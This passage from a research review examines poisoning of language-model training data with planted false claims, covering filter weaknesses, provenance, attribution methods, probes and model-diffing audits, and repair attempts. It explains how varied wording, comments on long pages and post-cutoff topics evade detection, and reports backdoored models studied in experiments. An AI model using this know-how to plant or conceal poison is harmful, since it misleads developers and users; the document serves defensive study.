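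Quality classifiers measure how closely a page resembles chosen examples. In the usual method, described in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), developers choose a small set of documents they consider good, train a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and keep the highest-scoring pages. A false article in the style of the good documents will tend to score well. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that these classifiers reward an encyclopedic style, so a document can pass because of how it is written. In one of Graf and colleagues' simulations, a page containing a comment that claimed gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. Its quality score was almost 300 times the threshold for its topic.

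Some developers consider accuracy. For *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models, the criteria for labelling 500,000 sample documents included factual reliability and the use of credible sources. The team then trained a small classifier to predict a single quality label that combined accuracy with the other criteria, so a well-organized false article might still be rated highly. The classifier also processed only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it would have missed a comment at the bottom of a long page.

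Toxicity filters look for things like threats, insults and sexual content, and a false claim about printers contains none of these. More generally, *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that training data can pass safety screening and still cause misalignment.

Duplicate filters remove documents that repeat one another. If an attacker posts the same comment under a thousand articles, the pages are still mostly different, so a filter that compares whole pages won't remove them. Comparing shorter passages would catch the copies but not paraphrases. Attackers have a reason to vary their text even without a filter, because Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents implant a claim more deeply.

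Filtering line by line would at least keep a short comment from passing just because the article around it is long and respectable. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used a language model to label individual lines from a sample of web pages, then trained a smaller classifier to label the whole dataset. Small models trained on the remaining text did better on a test of everyday reasoning, even with up to 25% less data. But the labels marked low-quality lines, not false ones, and the paper did not test the method on planted claims.

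### One poisoned document in a million

Suppose a developer had a good screen for planted claims, one that caught 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones. Suppose also that 10,000 of the developer's 10 billion documents were poisoned.

| | Poisoned documents | Good documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10,000 | 9,999,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | about 100 million |
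| Kept | 500 | about 9.9 billion |

About one in 10,500 flagged documents is poisoned. Reviewing each flagged document for one minute would take about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 years of full-time work.

The developer could instead delete everything the screen flags without reading it. That would remove 1% of the documents, much less than ordinary filters discard, and would cut the poisoned share from one in a million to about one in 20 million. The developer may therefore be able to remove most of the poison even though its low base rate makes it hard to find.

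A filter for plausible falsehoods would also remove some good documents. It would probably make few mistakes on bus timetables and many on satire, fiction, minority opinions, surprising new research and articles that debunk false claims. Even if it removed only 1% of good documents overall, it could remove a much larger share of those on a disputed subject, and the model would then learn that subject from a narrower range of sources.

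Deletion would also leave 500 poisoned documents. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief began to appear at 2,000 documents or more, so 500 might not be enough. To get 10,000 past the screen, the attacker would need 200,000 to reach it, twenty times as many as before. This assumes the screen would still catch 95% after attackers learned how it worked.

The 95% and 1% figures look optimistic compared with the results of real filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.941 for a classifier that flags whole documents. F1 combines the share of targets that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The invented screen would score about 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of poisoned and good documents. The real classifier scored lower even though it had the easier task of recognizing a subject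 area. The paper also found that document classifiers generalize poorly from low-quality labels. Labels for plausible falsehoods would often be low-quality, because people disagree about which claims are false.

A high F1 score on a balanced test can also be misleading. The screen that scored 0.97 would score about 0.0002 on the full invented collection, because nearly all its flags would be wrong.

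Running several screens in a row would help if their errors were unrelated. A second screen with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged documents, would leave a set in which about one document in 112 was poisoned. A third would leave about 18,600 documents, nearly half of them poisoned, which a team could read. But screens that rely on similar signs tend to misclassify the same documents.

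Searching only one topic also raises the share of flagged documents that are poisoned. If all 10,000 poisoned documents are among the collection's 100,000 documents about one vaccine, the screen flags 9,500 poisoned documents and only 900 good ones. But the developer would have to know which topic to search.

### Checking the facts

The most direct approach is to check whether each document is true, but this costs much more than scoring its quality. Gaperon's classifier processed 6.5 billion documents in about 2,800 GPU hours, or more than 2 million per GPU hour. A fact-checking system has to pick out the claims in each document, find evidence about each claim and compare the two. If 10 billion documents contained ten checkable claims each (an invented figure), checking all 100 billion claims would cost $10 million at a hundredth of a cent per claim and $1 billion at one cent.

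Cost is less of an obstacle with a small dataset. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers removed incorrect claims from fine-tuning documents and merged the remaining claims into a new training set. A developer could afford to do this for post-training data, and perhaps for the selected material in midtraining, but the claims in most of the pretraining text would remain unchecked.

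Even if computing were cheaper, a checker would still have to decide what counts as false. Most slanted comparisons, such as Citroën against Renault, have no correct answer, so the checker would have to delete them all, keep them all or judge how one-sided each one was. Tests of automated checkers mostly avoid these cases. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) asks models to identify misinformation in passages written to contradict known correct evidence, which may not exist for a new or disputed claim.

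Claims about recent events are also hard to check because the checking model was trained on an older crawl and has nothing to compare them with. If it searches the web instead, the pages an attacker planted to influence training may also turn up as supporting evidence, particularly on topics that few reliable sources cover.

A checker that relies on what a model already knows would also be best at catching blatant falsehoods, but catching these is least necessary because, as Slocum and colleagues found, they are the hardest to implant firmly.

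### Records of where a text came from

Developers who can't judge whether a claim is true can still check its provenance, the record of where the text came from, who could edit it and when it was collected. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 studies and listed provenance among the directions for future research. Most methods that use provenance to keep out poisoned text are still proposals, as the table shows.

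| Method | What it could stop | What it costs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Changes to a file after a dataset lists it | Files that have changed for innocent reasons | In use for some image datasets |
| Random snapshot order | Edits timed to just before Wikipedia copies an article | A longer snapshot, but no lost text | Proposed, with an estimate from past edits |
| Delayed snapshots | Edits that volunteers soon undo | Very recent information | Proposed, with an estimate from past edits |
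| Edit histories | Additions that few people have had time to review | Recent updates, if developers leave them out | Used to estimate the risk, not tested as a filter |
| Separating comments from articles | Planted comments | Useful discussions and answers | Proposed |
| Lower weight for openly editable pages | Posts that need no account | Some influence for honest contributors | Proposed |
| Comparing crawls over time | New comments on old pages | Genuine new comments | Proposed |
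| Detecting coordinated sources | Networks of sites that spread the same claims | Honest republishing, such as news agency reports | Used by investigators, not shown to work as a training filter |

A content hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues recommended hashes as a defense against attackers who buy expired domains. The method works, but it rejects files with any change at all. When they compared 2018 and 2023 downloads of one image dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their original hash. The rest had changed, for instance because a site had resized or cropped them. Codes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to fool them. Users also have to check the hashes. Two older face datasets had always included them, but among six popular download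 scripts for each dataset, Carlini and colleagues found only one that checked.

Hashes don't help when a web page is first collected, because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare it with. On Wikipedia, volunteers catch some bad edits, and developers can give them more time to do so. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a brief malicious edit, since editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

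Both estimates assume that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit. The benefit would also be smaller for articles and languages with few editors, and neither method would catch a false sentence that looks reasonable to reviewers. Developers could also use the edit history to leave out any sentence less than a month old, but this would protect only against falsehoods that someone corrects within that month.

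Ordinary websites rarely offer such a history. For these, Graf and colleagues suggest changing the software that extracts text so that it removes comments or filters them more strictly. This would be the most direct way to block their own attack. It might also remove a lot of useful text, because people answer one another's questions in comments and forums. Olmo 3's developers, for example, built midtraining data from Reddit.

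A milder option is to give less weight to pages where people can post without an account. By Graf and colleagues' counts, these make up less than 1% of crawled pages, so even a large reduction in their weight would lose little text. However, a rule for everything that outsiders can edit would also cover Wikipedia, one of the most useful sources in the collection.

Their third suggestion is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat new user posts as riskier. This might expose a campaign that suddenly adds comments to thousands of old articles. It would help much less with whole pages because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, there is no realistic limit on how much a web page can change between versions, so a large change is not suspicious in itself.

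None of these methods affects an attacker who owns the websites. Carlini and colleagues raise the possibility of trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. But the Pravda network copies the same material across dozens of sites, so counting sites would make its claims look well supported. The developer would have to use signs such as shared hosting, identical page designs and simultaneous posts to recognize that the sites belong together, and then count them as one source.

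Investigators mapped the Pravda network after it had published for months, so this kind of detection is possible, but it may come too late for a model already in training. It also misses copies on unrelated sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state news in their search.

A digital signature would make records harder to forge, because it confirms who published a text and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not confirm that the publisher told the truth. RT could sign its article about biolabs in Ukraine, and the BBC journalist could have signed the invented hot-dog ranking. Signatures would be more useful once a developer discovered that a source had planted claims, because reliable records would help the developer find everything else from that source.

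### Tracing an answer by its words

Developers can also trace a false answer back to the training documents behind it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models by searching for exact text matches. For one of these models, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens.

Searching that much text is fast because the team sorted every position in it alphabetically by the words that follow, so the system can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps those with the most unusual wording, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of ordinary length. When a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user could open training documents containing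 the same words and see which websites they came from.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer and isn't evidence that the answer is true. The method also misses documents that contributed to the answer but share no wording with it. Suppose a thousand planted documents give 450 °F as the temperature for baking cakes, each in different words. The model learns the claim from all of them and words it differently again. The longest match may then be "bake at 450 °F", which also appears in many ordinary pizza recipes.

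Modern paraphrasing leaves few matches between a text and its source. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) includes a legal text in which a language model changed "prisoner at the bar" to "defendant on trial" and kept the meaning. Even small changes can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short passages, but in longer ones each new name interrupted the match, and the true source no longer ranked first.

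Exact matches may also explain the wrong part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgments and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision.

A looser search is better at finding paraphrases. BM25, a standard ranking method, scores documents by how many of a query's words they contain and gives more weight to rare words. Writers can rephrase a claim about Citroën and Renault in many ways, but most versions will still name both companies. The method fails when the answer has few distinctive words. In the tests for *DebugLM* (2026), BM25 traced none of the short answers from one dataset. DebugLM instead trains the model to name the source of what it learned along with its answer. This requires source labels throughout training, so it can't help with an existing model, and even a correct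 label doesn't show whether the source was honest.

### Tracing an answer by its influence

Text search finds documents that resemble an answer. Training-data attribution tries to find the ones that caused it, usually with influence functions, which estimate how the answer would change if the model had trained without a given document. Training on any text pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called the gradient. For an answer q and a document d, with gradients g(q) and g(d), the influence is roughly

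influence of d on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

The score is high when training on the document and training on the answer would change the parameters in similar directions. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and dividing by it accounts for the parameters moving more easily in some directions than in others. Nobody can calculate H exactly for a large model, so researchers approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models usually stop before that point.

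*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of these methods on facts in pretraining data. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages, then traced about 5,400 facts through all of them. Their method, TrackStar, ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 51.5% of the facts, compared with 84.5% for BM25.

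TrackStar's passages still had more effect on the model. One further training step on a passage from its top ten raised the probability of the answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for a passage from BM25's. The passages that state a fact are therefore not always the ones that most affect whether a model gives it as an answer. For example, a passage that only repeats a city's name can make the model more likely to answer with that city. The passages that stated a fact and the passages that most affected the answer overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer, which is encouraging for work on larger models.

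Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 facts that the model got wrong, which is closer to what a poisoning investigator would do. For 28.5% of the wrong answers, at least one of the top ten passages supported the answer. Many of these answers were reasonable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor where the test expected "comedian". More often, the top passages matched only part of the question or answer, and the model had apparently guessed. A group of documents that all state the same false answer would stand out among these results if the method ranked them highly enough.

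Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's output, may not find the sentences that taught the model a claim. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on models trained with and without certain facts. To remove a fact, the researchers mainly deleted sentences that mentioned both of its halves, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then looked at facts that only the model trained on the full data had learned. At best, 35% of the sentences that influence functions ranked in the top ten mentioned both halves. In one set of results for models trained on Wikipedia, 19% mentioned both and 66% mentioned only one.

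The experiment also suggests that deleting every document that states a claim might not remove the claim from a retrained model. The Wikipedia model trained on the full data got 20.5% of the tested facts right, and the one trained without the supporting sentences still got 17.3%. The second model missed 261 facts that the first got right, but it gained some others. A planted falsehood may be easier to remove than these facts, because the rest of the web gives it less indirect support. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones.

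Influence methods can also fail when a claim is repeated in many different wordings. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When a single document stated each fact, the method TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, which matches words, still performed well, but the invented facts had unique names that made matching easy.

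Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging across a document's tokens. Only a few tokens express the fact, so the others outweigh them when a method scores the document as a whole. The usual gradient makes this worse because it contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives a token. As the model learns a false claim more thoroughly, this factor shrinks and the claim can become harder to trace. When p is 0.99, for example, the factor is only 0.01.

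Both problems have fairly simple remedies. The researchers removed the factor and scored each document by its most influential tokens alone. Across six methods, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Removing the factor also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. When the team deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on the facts fell by 40% with the factor removed, compared with 8% with it included, so the new ranking had found documents the model depended on. These results come from fine-tuning with one-token answers, and it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in pretraining.

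Influence methods are also hard to scale. Chang and colleagues needed 87 terabytes to store the gradients for their 365 million passages, and the OLMo model that Liu and colleagues traced was trained on almost nine times as many documents. A developer would probably narrow down the candidates with a word search before applying influence methods. Only retraining without the suspected documents would show directly that they had caused the false answer.

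### What developers have to disclose

All of these tracing methods need the training data, which most companies keep secret. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, companies must name the large public datasets they used, describe their licensed, user and synthetic data in general terms, and list their crawlers and when they collected pages. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list.

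Such a summary can help investigators of deployed chatbots with the dating problem. If a company stopped crawling before a campaign began, its crawled data can't contain the campaign's pages. Investigators can also use the listed domains to decide where to look more closely.

The summary does not list individual pages, show which documents survived filtering, or separate comments from articles. A claim planted in comments on ten thousand small blogs could leave no sign in it. Even if the summary listed no Pravda domains, the network's stories could still be in the training data, since other sites may have copied them.

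When a developer releases all of a model's training data, as with OLMo, anyone can search it for a planted claim. Attackers can also see which sources the developer uses and which filters their text would have to pass. Graf and colleagues raise this concern about open datasets but say nobody has yet measured how much the information would help an attacker.

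## Can a poisoned belief be found in a trained model?

A developer can trace a false answer to its source documents only after someone has noticed it. An auditor who starts with a finished model doesn't know whether an attacker planted a claim, or which one. The model's ordinary mistakes also make a planted claim harder to find. If a model gets 5% of a million factual questions wrong, the auditor has 50,000 wrong answers to explain, and an attacker may be responsible for only one of them.

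### Searching for a trigger

Methods for detecting backdoors rely on information that this auditor lacks. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and tested ways of finding the triggers. Their defender has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model.

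The best method was a simple look-up. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behavior appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. The researchers had made sure the trigger was among the candidates, so a real defender would probably do worse.

A poisoned belief has no trigger to find, but one group of ToxScreen models comes close. These models learned to write negatively about Elon Musk when a prompt concerned him, and the strongest version at each model size did so in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him. Hughes and colleagues point out that a token search can't reveal this to a defender who doesn't already suspect the target. A defender who suspects that Musk is the target can ask the model about him.

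### Why general benchmarks miss it

Developers routinely give new models broad tests of knowledge, but one false claim affects few of the questions. Tian and Rizoiu ran the 14,042 questions of MMLU on a 9-billion-parameter model that they had trained on false capitals. Its accuracy was 4.39 percentage points below that of the original model. The truthful control had lost almost as much:

change from original = change after truthful training + extra change after false training

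−4.39 = −4.08 − 0.31

The control shows that further training caused nearly all of the drop, whether the statements were true or false. Without the control, a developer might have suspected poisoning. The 0.31 points lost beyond the control's loss could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.86 to +0.24. That interval extends about 77 questions on either side of the estimate, so dozens of changed answers could go unnoticed. In a second experiment, with false claims about the spleen, the model lost 8.0 points, only 0.2 more than the control.

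Scores for individual subjects are slightly more informative. Accuracy on the subject "Global Facts" fell by 12.0 points after the training on capitals and by 2.0 after the training on the spleen. For college medicine, the losses were 0.6 and 9.2 points. An auditor might guess the topic of the training from this pattern. But the losses are measured against the original model, and training on true statements about the same topics might have caused them too. Many of the largest losses also had no obvious connection to the topic. Accuracy on abstract algebra, for instance, fell by at least 10 points in both experiments.

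A test of truthfulness doesn't solve the problem either. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by up to 10% compared with clean fine-tuning, and they suggest treating such shifts as a warning sign. However, the models that disparaged Musk tended to score higher than the clean ones, so a poisoned model can look more truthful than a clean one. Measuring the shift also requires a matched clean model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

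### Truth probes

Researchers can also look inside the model. As a model processes a statement, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear truth probe multiplies these by a set of weights and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant. Researchers choose w and b so that statements they know to be true get positive scores and false ones get negative scores. They then apply the probe to other statements. The probe requires access to the model's internals and a statement to test.

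Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to models with implanted claims. For most claims, the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the fact it had replaced as false. The exceptions were mainly the most egregious claims. If an auditor scanned a million statements with this probe, it would therefore usually classify the planted one as true.

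In its summary of the work, Anthropic takes such errors as a sign that the model genuinely believes the claim. That conclusion seems too strong for this probe, because the probe made the same errors when the false claim was only in the prompt, and models given the claim that way often gave it up in an argument.

A stricter version, adversarial probing, looks for any direction in the activations that separates planted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one 8-billion-parameter model and added 20 topics they had left alone. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. They included the implanted true facts to keep the probe from just learning to recognize material from synthetic documents.

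This probe detected most of the false claims, including the egregious ones. It missed three of the five claims about events before the model's training cutoff and every claim about later events, which are an obvious target for an attacker.

Even a successful detection doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim. The researchers found that one adversarial probe partly responded to how "normal" a statement seemed. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have relied on this difference. Such a probe could still help an auditor, since any reliable mark of planted text is useful. But the researchers trained it on other falsehoods that they had implanted in the same way. An auditor could plant practice falsehoods in a copy of the model and train a probe on them, but nobody has shown that this probe would recognize falsehoods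 planted by someone else.

### When the probe and the answers disagree

A probe may be more useful for finding claims that a model repeats without fully absorbing. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on false versions of 12 recent events and facts. They measured the probe's preference for the truth as

margin = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

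where s is the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A positive margin means that the probe still favors the truth.

The researchers generated one set of training answers by instructing a model to assert the falsehood, and another by describing a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. Models trained on the first set stated the falsehood, but many kept a positive margin. After training on the second set, most margins were negative. Planted articles that present a false claim as ordinary fact are probably more like the second set.

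The models that kept representing the truth also showed more side effects. After the first kind of training, models with a larger remaining margin more often gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions (a correlation of 0.96 on one test, excluding one exceptional fact). The coherent version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. An auditor may therefore see fewer signs of a falsehood that a model has absorbed well.

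Different measures of belief can also contradict one another, so two auditors who each used a different measure could reach opposite conclusions. In a separate experiment, models fine-tuned on wrong answers to math and trivia questions wrote wrong answers but still gave the right option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The probe became worse at telling the right and wrong answers apart.

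### How reliable are the probes?

Probes can work almost perfectly on statements like their training examples and fail on slightly different ones. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an "honesty direction" with an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions. Its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions.

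Probes can also fail on negated statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect on such facts from the fourth layer onward, but between layers 4 and 10 it labeled almost every negated statement incorrectly, with true and false reversed. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical questions mostly still worked when the tone changed but failed on questions from a different exam collection.

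*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the others but failed on certain kinds of lying, such as telling users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, but training it requires examples of each kind in advance.

More fundamentally, a probe may partly measure familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that a model's internal representation of whether a statement is true depends on how closely the statement resembles text from pretraining. If so, planting a claim in that text would raise the claim's truth score on a probe simply by making it familiar.

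### The Jacobian lens

Sutradhar and Roger read a model's internal state as words instead of a single score. They used a Jacobian lens, which refines the logit lens by adding a fitted linear map from a middle layer to the final one. They put a statement in the prompt, applied the lens just after it, and counted how many of the lens's top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong", "fake" or their Chinese equivalents.

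| Model | Statement in the prompt | Falsity words, average over layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | Other models' false claims | 0.324 |

After training, the false claim a model was trained on looked as true under the lens as a real fact, so the lens wouldn't flag a well-planted belief in a model examined by itself. But the claim's reading differs greatly between the original and trained models, so an auditor with the weights of both could run many candidate statements through each and look for ones whose reading had dropped sharply after training.

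The last row of the table complicates this plan, because training on one falsehood also lowered the reading for others. The researchers saw a larger drop in related models they had trained to accept any false fact in the prompt. Those models' readings for plain false statements outside the usual format were 0.31 to 0.34, compared with 1.74 for the original model. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so a badly fitting lens doesn't seem to be the cause.

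It is also unclear how well the reading tracks belief. When a user objected, one of these models more often gave up the facts with more falsity words (a rank correlation of −0.37). Another showed no relationship (+0.03). The first model had also been trained, through reinforcement learning, to use a false fact without naming the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training directly against one measure of belief makes their results harder to trust.

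### Looking without a suspect claim

Probes and lenses can only test statements that someone supplies. Other methods try to show an auditor where to look.

| Method | Access needed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare activations before and after an update | Weights of both versions | The topic of a narrow update |
| Compare next-token scores before and after an update | Scores for the whole vocabulary from both versions, which must use the same tokens | The topic of a narrow update |
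| Have a language model compare two models' answers | Ordinary chat access to both | Broad differences in behavior |
| Compare the internal features of unrelated models | Internal activations of both | Features that only one model has |
| Measure another model's surprise at an answer | The answer, and token probabilities from the other model | Individual answers worth checking |
| Repeat questions in different wordings and tasks | Ordinary chat access | Beliefs that one direct question misses |
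| Ask whether invented things are real | Probabilities of particular words | General damage from false text |

### Comparing versions before and after an update

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran random web text through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this difference into words and also added it back into the model to exaggerate its effect. A model trained on false claims about cakes produced words such as "culinary", even though the web text had nothing to do with baking.

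They gave these clues to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 models, 20 of which had learned false facts. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. But the agent with the clues got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

The traces were weaker when the training text was more varied. With equal numbers of false documents and ordinary web pages, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the topic. Slocum and colleagues normally used the same mix, and their models still absorbed the claims. Broad training of the kind used to turn a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

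Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got better results from the models' outputs alone. At each position in ordinary text, they calculated how much the update had raised the score of every possible next token v:

Δ(v) = score of v after the update − score of v before

They then counted which tokens were most often among the largest increases. This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mix they tried, including one with two ordinary pages for each false document. It also separated the two topics in a model that had learned false facts about cakes and code comments. In a test on models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to more than a third of the biases.

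These methods can point an auditor to the topic of a planted claim, but they don't identify the claim itself. If the word "cake" comes up, the auditor can ask the model about baking, and a few questions might reveal the planted temperature of 450 °F. But even in the most diluted test, a third of the text was false. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, there would be 999 ordinary tokens for each planted one, and an update on a new web crawl would bring up words from thousands of harmless topics. The methods are therefore much better suited to checking a small fine-tuning run than a pretraining run.

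An auditor with only chat access can have another language model describe how the two versions' answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that this works about as well as a method based on internal features. But it usually picks up more abstract differences, so it may miss one as concrete as a changed baking temperature. Any comparison also assumes that the earlier version is clean. If the false claim was in the original pretraining data, both versions will have it.

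### Comparing independently trained models

A model from another developer may not have learned the same falsehood. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares two models with different architectures and looks for internal features that only one of them has. This can reveal unexpected differences in behavior, but unrelated models differ in so many ways that one false fact would be easy to overlook.

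Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, check individual answers instead. A second model reads the first model's answer, and its surprise is

surprise = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log p(token))

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability the second model gives each one. In their example, Llama says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen gives that year a low probability.

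On MMLU, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. This could matter for poisoning because a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood may not be uncertain about it. The second model didn't have to be more capable than the first for the measure to work on MMLU. But results varied a lot between pairs of models. On one set of trivia questions, a small Llama model's own uncertainty did better than Qwen's surprise (0.80 against 0.69).

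Gorbett and Jana tested ordinary errors, not planted ones. The second model will assign a planted claim a low probability only if it hasn't learned the claim too, and it could have, since many developers draw on Common Crawl. An auditor would do better to choose a second model that has different training data, or that was trained before the suspected campaign, than one that differs only in design. Even then, disagreement over whether Citroën or Renault has better roadside assistance wouldn't show that either model was wrong.

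### Asking in more than one way

An auditor with only chat access can still vary the questions, but rewording a direct question may not be enough because of the audit gap. Tian and Rizoiu asked about each capital in five wordings, and decisions still changed on some facts that passed this test.

Auditors would therefore probably spend their time better on varying the task than on adding paraphrases. If a model uses an inverse cube law in a physics problem but rejects it when criticising a passage, the inconsistency reveals the planted belief. This check works best on implausible claims, since models in Slocum and colleagues' tests mostly applied the more plausible ones consistently across tasks.

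### Damage to the sense of what is real

An auditor who doesn't know what the false documents were about can also test whether a model has become more likely to treat invented things as real, an effect that Sutradhar and Roger found. In their test, the original model gave invented names an average 0.8% probability of being real. For 25 models that had each learned one false claim, the average was 34.3%. The probabilities for real things hardly changed, so the gap between real and invented names shrank from 93.8 to 62.0 percentage points. Famous fiction was much less affected.

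This is a promising warning sign, since ordinary benchmarks did not detect the damage. But each model had trained on 10,000 documents about its claim, and none was compared with a model trained on a similar number of true documents. Training on confident text about unfamiliar things might make a model more credulous even if the text were accurate. Nobody has shown that the effect appears when the false documents are a tiny share of a pretraining set that also contains a lot of fiction.

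## Can a poisoned belief be repaired?

A developer who finds a false belief in a finished model can try to change the model's weights, or leave them alone and control what reaches users. Repairs to the weights are hard to judge, because a repaired model can answer a direct question about the belief correctly and still be damaged.

### Further training without the claim

The simplest repair is to keep training on clean text and hope that the false claim fades. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the planted brand preferences from Graf and colleagues' larger models. Tian and Rizoiu got the opposite result with models that had learned false capitals. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for another 2,048 steps on geography statements that left out the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, with an increase in all three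 runs.

Further training on fresh background text didn't help much either. Afterward, a Llama model still gave the false capital for 11 of 12 countries, and a Gemma model did so for all 12.

The rise from 121 to 146 may be partly due to the sentence structure of the geography statements. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studied models that had been made to forget facts and then recovered them during harmless fine-tuning, and it attributes much of the recovery to similar sentence structure. Sentences about other countries' capitals could likewise have given the model practice at the kind of answer in which it had learned the falsehood. But Tian and Rizoiu didn't test this explanation, and their models had never been made to forget anything.

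### Training on the truth

Tian and Rizoiu also gave poisoned models the same amount of training on true statements about the affected countries. The poisoning had either replaced the true statements with false ones or added false statements beside them. They then tested the models with direct questions and with the capital game, in which a fixed rule picks one of eight cities from the model's yes-or-no answers, so chance is 12.5%.

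| | False statements replaced true ones | False statements added beside true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models prefer the true capital after correction | 96.4–100% | 98.8% |
| Poisoned models' game accuracy before correction | 81.1–93.5% | 88.8% |
| Poisoned models' game accuracy after correction | 10.8% | 82.7% |
| Clean models' game accuracy after the same correction | 88.4% | No consistent difference from poisoned models |

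Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the answer but not the decisions based on it. In the replacement study, though, before the correction, the poisoned models still played the game well. The correction therefore seems to have destroyed a skill that the poisoning had left mostly intact.

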